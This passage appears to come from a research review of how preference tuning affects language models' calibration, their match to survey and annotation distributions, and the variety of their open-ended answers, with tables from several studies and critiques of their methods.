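Annotators are comparably inconsistent when they rate how similar two responses are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who saw a pair again in reverse order gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity being rated.

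*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some recorded judgments don't express any preference. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers people give because someone asked. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other judgments express preferences that people construct on the spot. One annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later rated the same reply at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

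Some PRISM annotators rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of these inconsistent pairs, all involving identical text, and called 57% of them non-attitudes. That percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset, because the researchers selected only inconsistent pairs.

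Results from a second dataset, PluriHarms, suggest that majority votes may not remove this kind of noise. The more consistent half of its annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent, so the filter may favor strict raters over careful ones.

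A split can also appear when people are content with either answer. In a pilot study, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that annotators judged replies as either reasonable or not and struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. Forcing them to choose added noise and lowered their agreement. In such cases, people can split 50/50 between two answers even though nearly 100% of them approve of each, so a model that always gives the same answer leaves almost nobody dissatisfied.

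## How much calibration is lost on questions with a right answer

The effect of tuning on a model's probabilities is easiest to see on questions with a right answer, because nobody has to choose a population to compare the probabilities with. These questions also bear on a disagreement between the affirmative and negative views about whether a correction can recover what the probabilities expressed before tuning. A suitable correction can do this if tuning only stretches the probabilities, but not if it scrambles them.

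### Probabilities of lettered answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They listed lettered options in each prompt and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. The questions came from BIG-Bench (a large collection of tasks), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and three smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

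Calibration also depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the largest model gave that option too little probability. When asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, the same model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

In a quick side experiment, they also tested models tuned with RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. It replaces the probability p_i of each option with

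q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 throughout, which turns a 95/5 split between two options into 76/24. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

In the formula for the optimal tuned model, tuning adds (r_A − r_B)/β to the reference model's log odds. If the reward difference is always k times those log odds, tuning multiplies them by 1 + k/β, and a temperature of 1 + k/β undoes this exactly. Otherwise, no single temperature can restore the original log odds for every question. Suppose the reference model gives its top answers to two questions probabilities of 80% and 60%, and tuning adds 2.2 to the log odds of both. The probabilities become 97% and 93%. A temperature of 2.6 returns the first to 80% but the second only to 73%.

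The success of a single temperature adjustment suggests that tuning had mostly made these models' probabilities more extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after tuning on the same subset of MMLU, plotting the probability of every option against how often it was right. The base model's probabilities closely matched those frequencies, and tuning hurt its calibration significantly. But on multiple-choice questions from various exams, the two versions did equally well on average. Tuning had changed the probabilities without making the top answer less reliable, which is what stretching would do. A temperature correction would have tested this more directly, but OpenAI's report doesn't include one. On the negative view, a tuned model's probabilities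 may not express its confidence at all.

Overconfidence also varies between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 to a group of its answers to medical licensing questions, and 93% of them were right. Among GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability, only 55% were right. The two models differ in many ways besides tuning, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

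### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments that extended the test from multiple-choice answers to free-form ones. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are some form of "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with open models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought reasoning followed by an answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word, phrase or sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small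 model can get most questions wrong and still be calibrated if its wrong answers are scattered enough.

Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The maximum calibration error depends on accuracy. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question has a confidence of 100%, so if it is right on 60% of questions, its calibration error is 0.40.

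Grouping removes the effect of how answers are worded, but rephrasing the question can still change a model's distribution of answers considerably, as Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping from Meaning*. They found that the spread of answers was a better guide to which ones were right when they sampled across several paraphrases of the question.

### Why log loss produces calibration

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the result to log loss, the cross-entropy used in pretraining. Suppose that when a model's confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top group by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, would bring the confidence down to 60%. The average loss per question would change by

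−0.6 · ln(6/7) − 0.4 · ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it cannot lower its loss by adjusting the top group's probability based only on its confidence. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss with a simple adjustment of this kind.

The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This improvement should be easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its final answers before it writes the first token, because it has to start adjusting its probabilities at that token.

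To test this, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on learned this distribution easily, the model was well calibrated. Neither was true of the models that used chain-of-thought reasoning, or of the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

Reasoning breaks the mechanism because the final answer depends on steps that the model hasn't written yet. Base models were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems without reasoning, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on competition-level ones. Flattening their probabilities would improve calibration on the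 hard problems but worsen it on the easy ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find out which stage of tuning harms calibration. The base model and a version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this because supervised tuning, like pretraining, uses log loss. The comparison is well controlled, since each version builds on the one before, but it covers only one family of models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also concludes that supervised tuning gives well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms lead to overconfidence.

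Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the DPO result to DPO's lack of a proper loss, which is true for predicting text. But DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule for predicting which of two answers a person will prefer, so the implicit reward could be accurate even if the model's answers are miscalibrated.

### What the repairs restore

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature fitted on one kind of text works on another. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of four tuned models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset.

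| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A single temperature fitted on similar questions removed more than 80% of the calibration error in Llama and Mistral and about half in Vicuna and OLMo. Before this correction, Mistral was close to the worst possible overconfidence for its accuracy of 60%, which would have been an error of 0.40 if it had been certain of every answer. The temperature from Alpaca reduced the error in two models and increased it in the other two. Undoing the stretching therefore requires questions with known answers from the same domain.

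AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE after correction doesn't show. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC for three tuned models on four sets of open questions. The averages were 0.74 to 0.79, even though the models' ECE was 0.17 to 0.26. Tuning had not erased the information about which answers were right, but without the base models' scores we can't tell how much was lost.

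The size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure confidence. When Jin and colleagues sampled free answers to trivia questions and grouped them by meaning, the four models in the table had errors of only 0.05 to 0.14, with Mistral at 0.07. The questions were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but a model that is severely overconfident in its letter probabilities may be less overconfident in its sampled answers.

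Other repairs retrain the model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds calibration as a goal of further fine-tuning and reports better calibration for a Llama model tuned with DPO. It also reports that fine-tuning for better performance eventually takes a model into a "non-calibratable regime", where keeping calibration error low requires an extra penalty.

The method did less well in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop it. When they trained and tested on similar questions, it raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points but left all four models with an ECE of about 0.24. Every model except Mistral was better calibrated without correction.

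Jin and colleagues' method rewards high entropy while requiring the model to keep predicting its training data well. Training on Alpaca with this method reduced calibration error on multiple-choice questions to between 0.04 and 0.11. Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in three models but fell by 8 points in Mistral. The entropy reward alone would favor equal probabilities for every answer, so the method depends on starting from an overconfident model. When data from the same domain as the questions were available, plain temperature scaling had a lower calibration error on all four models.

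*Know When You're Wrong* proposes following reinforcement learning with a round of supervised tuning on the model's own outputs. In its experiments, supervised tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, which means the confidence scores were not just rescaled but separated right from wrong answers better.

Yu and colleagues instead changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers. Each answer earns

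Q + λ · [Q · a + (1 − Q) · (1 − a)]

where Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Right answers earn more when they agree with one another, and wrong answers earn more when they don't. Suppose five answers are right, two share the same mistake and one makes a mistake of its own. With λ at 1, each right answer earns 1.57, each shared mistake 0.86 and the lone mistake 1.

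The table shows averages over the four sets of questions. "Correctness only" means reinforcement learning with Q as the whole reward.

| Model | Measure | As released | Correctness only | Semantic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | ECE | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ECE | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
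| Mistral, 7 billion | ECE | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Average accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone. The gains also carried over to question sets that Yu and colleagues hadn't used in training. They computed confidence from the entropy of the groups, so a 70/30 split between two answers counts as 54% confidence, and their ECE figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

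The semantic reward makes agreement a better sign of correctness, but accurate probabilities don't maximize it. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability p and otherwise makes a different mistake each time. If that answer has a chance c of being right and λ is 1, the average reward over many samples is 1 + (2c − 1) · p². This is highest at p = 1 if c is above one half, and at p = 0 if c is below. A fully optimized model would therefore always give an answer with a 55% chance of being right and never give one with a 45% chance. The measured improvement came from a limited run on 10,000 questions, and longer training could make confidence too extreme again.

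### From correctness to choice shares

All of these results concern the chance that an answer is right, and a calibration fix that works for questions with a right answer can be wrong for questions of opinion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more training data can reduce, and uncertainty that comes from the question itself. As a model learns more geography, its confidence in the right capital should approach 100%, but as it learns more about a population that is split 70/30, its prediction of the majority's share should settle at 70%.

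A temperature fitted on factual questions corrects for how often the model is wrong, which has no fixed relation to how often people disagree. Even a temperature fitted on opinion data may not help much, as Meister and colleagues found with Llama 3 70B.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also covers only the probability of the top answer. They consider calibration of the whole distribution too demanding to expect in general. A model could therefore accurately estimate how often its top answer is correct and still divide the remaining probability badly. This hardly matters for a trivia question, but predicting how people answer a survey question with five options requires estimating the share who choose each one.

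Their theory doesn't guarantee calibration on questions about common misconceptions either, because a base model learns to repeat a mistake as often as it appears in the training texts. That rate is closer to a choice share than to a probability of being correct, but it reflects the people who wrote about the subject, and they may differ from the people a survey would reach.

What does carry over is the reasoning about losses. A training signal produces accurate probabilities only for the quantity that it scores properly:

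| Training signal | What the best probabilities match |
|---|---|
| Log loss on text | How often each continuation occurs in the training text |
| Bradley–Terry or DPO loss on individual votes | How often people prefer one answer to the other |
| Brier score on a stated confidence | How often the answer is right |
| Average reward for a right or popular answer | No frequency, since always giving the best answer scores highest |

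By the same reasoning, training a model with log loss on individual people's answers should move its probabilities toward the share of people who chose each answer, provided the training data keep every person's answer and not just the majority answer.

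## How closely tuned models match opinion and annotation data

Surveys and annotation projects record how people's answers were divided, so researchers can compare a model's distribution with the human one question by question. The most direct test uses models as released, with no extra training on human answers. Santurkar et al. (2023) ran this test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* using OpinionQA, a benchmark of questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which surveys a representative sample of Americans. Base models matched the panel's answers better than tuned models did. Durmus et al. (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA and found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers from Anthropic's Claude more similar to those of people who speak those languages.

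Both teams used the probabilities that models assigned to the option letters. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, object that these probabilities are poorly calibrated, and ask models to give percentages instead. The early results therefore show how tuned models answer the questions themselves, but don't test what they can report about people.

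### What SimBench measures

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) converts 20 datasets to a single multiple-choice format and tests 45 models on them. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, quiz questions and ratings of jokes, and their participants come from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes the group of people whose answers the model must predict. In 7,167 test cases the group is all the participants in a dataset, and in another 6,343 it is narrower, such as people aged 30 to 49.

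The score is based on the total variation distance (TV) between the model's distribution and the human one:

S = 100 · (1 − TV(human, model) / average TV(human, equal shares))

The average covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores 0 on average.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tuned | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tuned | 34.55 |
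| DeepSeek-R1 | Tuned, with reasoning | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Tuned | 28.40 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | Base (the best of its type) | 15.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Tuned | −12.04 |

Claude's average distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for equal shares. Ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues infer from Claude's score of 40.80 that its predictions are still closer to equal shares than to the human answers. The score doesn't show this, because it measures only a prediction's distance from the human answers, not its direction. Suppose people divide 70/30 and the average distance for equal shares is 0.20. A model that predicts 82/18 and one that predicts 58/42 both score 40, although the first exaggerates the majority and the second understates it.

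A score of 100 is also unattainable on some datasets. The gambles dataset averages 17 responses per question. If the true split is 70/30, the votes of 17 people differ from it by about 9 percentage points on average, so even an exact prediction of the true split would score only about 57 on such questions.

Models did best on ordinary survey questions, with scores of up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy theories and jokes, they often did worse than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder for models to represent views that the training discourages. That explanation fits the results on Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy theories better than the results on jokes.

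The five best models also did slightly worse on narrower groups than on the whole population answering the same questions. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because the benchmark was designed to include questions on which groups differ most.

Larger models generally scored higher, but this may depend on the task. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that the smallest versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 averaged 60.3 on its benchmark's own scale, while the full-size versions averaged 56.5. Hu and colleagues also report that SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge but only 0.48 with a mathematics test. With only eight models, the 95% interval around the lower correlation runs from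 about −0.34 to 0.89, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by comparing 13 base models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers, which is 1 for an even split. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared near an entropy of 0.8 (about a 76/24 split on a two-option question) and became a loss above that.

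The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions. In a regression on individual predictions, entropy, the model and the dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in distance. So how divided people are on a question only weakly predicts how well a model will do on it.

The base models' advantage on divisive questions may come from spreading their predictions fairly evenly across the answers, rather than from better information about people's opinions. A model that always gave each answer an equal share would show the same pattern more strongly, because its error is largest where people agree and zero where they divide evenly. The base models' overall scores were not far from this baseline, and the best was 15.90.

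Hu and colleagues then used mediation analysis to separate the part of tuning's effect that passes through the entropy of the model's distribution from the part that doesn't. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the drop in entropy lowered the result by about 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following, for a net gain of 4.72 points.

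However, both numbers are uncertain because the researchers used letter probabilities for the base models but asked the tuned models for percentages. The 6.46 points include every effect that doesn't pass through entropy, including any effect of this change in method. The change also makes the loss of 1.74 uncertain, because the same model's letter probabilities and stated percentages can have very different entropies.

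### Comparisons that use one method

An appendix to SimBench scores several tuned models on both the probabilities they assign to answer letters and the percentages they state. The letter probabilities scored much worse than the stated percentages, often far below zero, and also worse than the letter probabilities of the base models. The appendix doesn't report stated percentages for base models, so it can't show how much tuning improves the stated percentages.

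Grief-Albert and colleagues report results for all four combinations for three pairs of models, although they sampled free-text answers, whereas SimBench used letter probabilities. The table shows how many points tuning adds or removes when their reported average distances are converted to a scale like SimBench's.

| Model | Base sampled, tuned stated | Both stated | Both sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
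| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +18 | +8 | −72 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | −14 | −3 | −46 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | +33 | +14 | −56 |

The first column mixes methods much as SimBench does. In the two pairs that improved, more than half of the apparent gain came from the change of method. If the same holds for SimBench's models, its net gain of 4.72 points overstates how much tuning improves stated percentages and does not show the large loss in sampled answers.

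Their results also give a rough check on whether tuning helps less where people are more divided. When both versions of Qwen3 stated percentages, tuning reduced the distance by 0.074 for Democrats and 0.077 for very liberal people, the two groups whose answers were furthest from an even split. For the other five populations, the change ranged from a 0.025 reduction to a 0.021 increase. The pattern was similar but weaker in the larger Olmo model and absent in the smaller one. This supports SimBench's finding, but the two groups with the largest reductions are both on the political left, so tuning may instead have made the models better at predicting the answers of people on the left.

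SimBench contains another useful comparison. It includes OLMo 2 after each stage of training, and all the tuned versions stated percentages:

| OLMo 2 | Supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Preference tuning with DPO raised the score by 30 points in the mid-sized model and 8.5 in the largest, but lowered it by 8 in the smallest. The last training stage made little difference. Preference tuning therefore doesn't generally damage a model's ability to state how people's judgments divide, and in larger models it may help.

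Centaur allows a clean comparison of letter probabilities. Binz and colleagues made it by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. SimBench treats Centaur as a base model.

| Llama 3.1 | Base, letter probabilities | Trained on human choices, letter probabilities | General tuning, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.12 | 14.50 | −0.15 |
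| 70 billion | 1.21 | 8.54 | 16.56 |

Training on human choices made letter probabilities more accurate in both Centaur and the smaller Minitaur, as one would expect if log loss on individual answers moves probabilities towards choice shares. These two models did better as human disagreement grew, while the generally tuned models did best where people agreed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training improve prediction in different ways and that future models should combine them. The comparison between the two kinds of training again involves two methods, so it can't show which kind taught a model more about people.

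### Newer models and the World Values Survey

The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that its stated percentages had an average distance of 0.142 from the answers to Pew's economic questions. That is about 48 on SimBench's scale, compared with 32 for the best open model they tested. The distance was 0.119 for very liberal Americans and 0.174 for very conservative ones.

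Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on an easier task, in which the models were given a country's overall result and predicted how a group within it differed. On recent opinion surveys their average distance was about 0.061, compared with 0.068 for a simple rule that adds each group's usual deviation to the national result. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the national result, not the models. Imam's company sells a competing model, which did about as well as the Claude models on these surveys but worse on new questions.

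Recent models still distort opinion when they predict answers one respondent at a time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares three of them with recorded answers about vaccines:

| | Respondents | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral on vaccine safety | about 25% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| A great deal of confidence in federal oversight | 43% | 5% | 14% | 28% |

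The neutral option could disappear from a model's answers even if the model estimated each respondent's views accurately. If "neutral" is everyone's second most likely answer, a model that always gives the most likely one never chooses it. This can't explain all the errors, since GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of respondents in the middle category on the oversight question, where 43% had chosen the highest. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) describes a related tendency for models given little information about each person to reduce a varied population to a few simplified types.

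When Jang and colleagues varied the prompt's wording and the order of the options from one simulated respondent to the next, GPT-4o's error on Pew questions fell by 21%, but it was still well above the error when the model was simply asked for percentages.

Liu and colleagues asked eight models for percentages on 144 questions from the World Values Survey and compared them with each country's answers. On their alignment score, which is based on the Wasserstein distance, a perfect match is 1. GPT-5 ranked first with an average of 0.8621. For a question with four ordered options, that score means answers would have to move by an average of about 0.4 steps to turn GPT-5's distribution into the real one.

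Giving every answer option an equal share can also score well. It would score about 0.82 against the answers of Americans as a whole on the four-option Pew questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used. The prompts used for the ranking also named no country, so a high average doesn't show whether a model can predict how Egyptians' answers differ from Americans'.

The tests that name a country are more informative. The table gives GPT-5's scores:

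| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.835 | 0.883 |
| Chinese or German, no country named | 0.860 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.895 | 0.913 |
| Chinese or German, country named | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| As above, with five real distributions as examples | 0.904 | 0.922 |

Naming China reduced GPT-5's error for that country by more than a third, so the model had specific information that its default answers didn't reflect. Switching to the local language then reduced the error very little further. The language switch helped most other models more, and Liu and colleagues found that it improved results in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues, who tested a single model and used the probabilities it assigned to answer letters, got a different result.

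### Predicting which items divide annotators

Annotation data are closer than opinion surveys to the judgments used in preference tuning. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used posts labeled for hate speech, comments labeled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and HelpSteer2, in which annotators compare chatbot responses. It compared ordinary tuned models, both with and without a request to reason first, to DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

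One measure was the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, where disagreement is p(1 − p) for a share p. The table shows averages over models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, all of which wrote their predictions as percentages. DeBERTa is a small text classifier that the researchers trained on the recorded shares.

| Data | Ordinary models | Ordinary models, asked to reason | Reasoning models | DeBERTa |
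|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Untrained models predicted only weakly which items divide people. Training on human labels helped a great deal, except on HelpSteer2, the only dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Most items have only a few votes, so even a perfect predictor would fall well short of a correlation of 1.

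Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement. Their main evidence is that reasoning models beat ordinary ones in only 18% of matched comparisons on items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority. But this test mainly rewards predictions near 50%, because a predictor that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on such items, while the average errors of both kinds of model were between 19 and 29 points.

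Choosing items by their recorded votes also makes them look more divisive than they are. If 80% of people would choose one label, five annotators still split 3 to 2 in its favor about 20% of the time. On randomly chosen items, reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. The results are better evidence that reasoning models give more one-sided percentages than that they contain less information about disagreement.

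A possible explanation comes from 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them identically, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reasoning text from the model's own effect. The text almost entirely determined whether the top answer was right, but the model's prior tendencies accounted for more than 80% of the differences in how it ranked the options.

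More reasoning didn't help much on SimBench either. A larger reasoning budget raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0, and letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5.

### Emotion labels

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept all 28 emotion categories of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. They sampled 40 labels per comment from each of four models and compared them with the labels of three to five annotators. They measured the difference between the model and human label distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

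| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.47 |

The models' labels varied only slightly more on comments that divided annotators. RoBERTa did better on both measures, but its lead may be inflated if some test comments were in its training data.

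The four models also often chose different labels from the annotators, so the title's contrast between labels and uncertainty is too simple. On comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, leaving no human uncertainty to capture, the models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The four models did well on emotions that people name with typical words, such as gratitude, and badly on ones that depend on context, such as realization. All but Qwen3 also chose "neutral" too rarely and disapproval too often.

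Rescaling the models' distributions with a single temperature reduced the divergence by only 1% to 4%, since flattening a distribution can't correct it when it favors the wrong emotion. A separate correction for each emotion reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% in three models but increased it in Qwen3. Inoshita and colleagues didn't ask the models what percentage of annotators would choose each emotion, so their results apply only to the labels models produce.

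Differences between models may be more informative than repeated samples from one model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human coders and finds that the models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide people. In the more reliable datasets, the models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since no label can match most coders when the coders are divided. But disagreement among the models is measured without human votes, so researchers could use it to decide which texts need more annotators.

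## Where variety in open-ended answers is lost

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a fixed list of answers, as a survey question does. Researchers who study free text usually have no distribution of human answers to compare a model with, so they measure how much the model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. A common method turns each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between all pairs. Other methods count distinct word sequences or use a second model to check whether two answers contradict each other.

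*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes early experiments in which RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across texts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, made the summaries even less varied.

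Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether people's essays become more alike when they write with a model. They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3 on another third, and with suggestions from the tuned InstructGPT on the rest. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it assisted. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the main points of essays on the same topic scored 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. It came from the model's passages, since the writers' own passages stayed as varied as when they worked alone.

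### Which stage of training narrows answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the variety of answers through the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 seven-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, including mathematics, stories and contested questions of value.

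The versions form three lines. The Think models were first trained to imitate 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the Think models at that stage and were trained to imitate 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

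| Line | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for the Instruct line is measured from the base model, but its supervised tuning started from a Think model that had 38% of the base model's variety left, and raised that to 62%. Supervised tuning can therefore narrow or widen the range of a model's answers, depending on the examples. Most of the loss in the Think line came before any preference tuning. Jang and colleagues similarly found that OLMo 2 got worse at sampling from a stated distribution before it was trained on any preference data.

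DPO removed more variety from models that had more left. The 23-point loss in the Instruct line can't be attributed to human preferences alone, because its DPO data included pairs judged by a GPT model. The RL-Zero results also don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because those models learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model.

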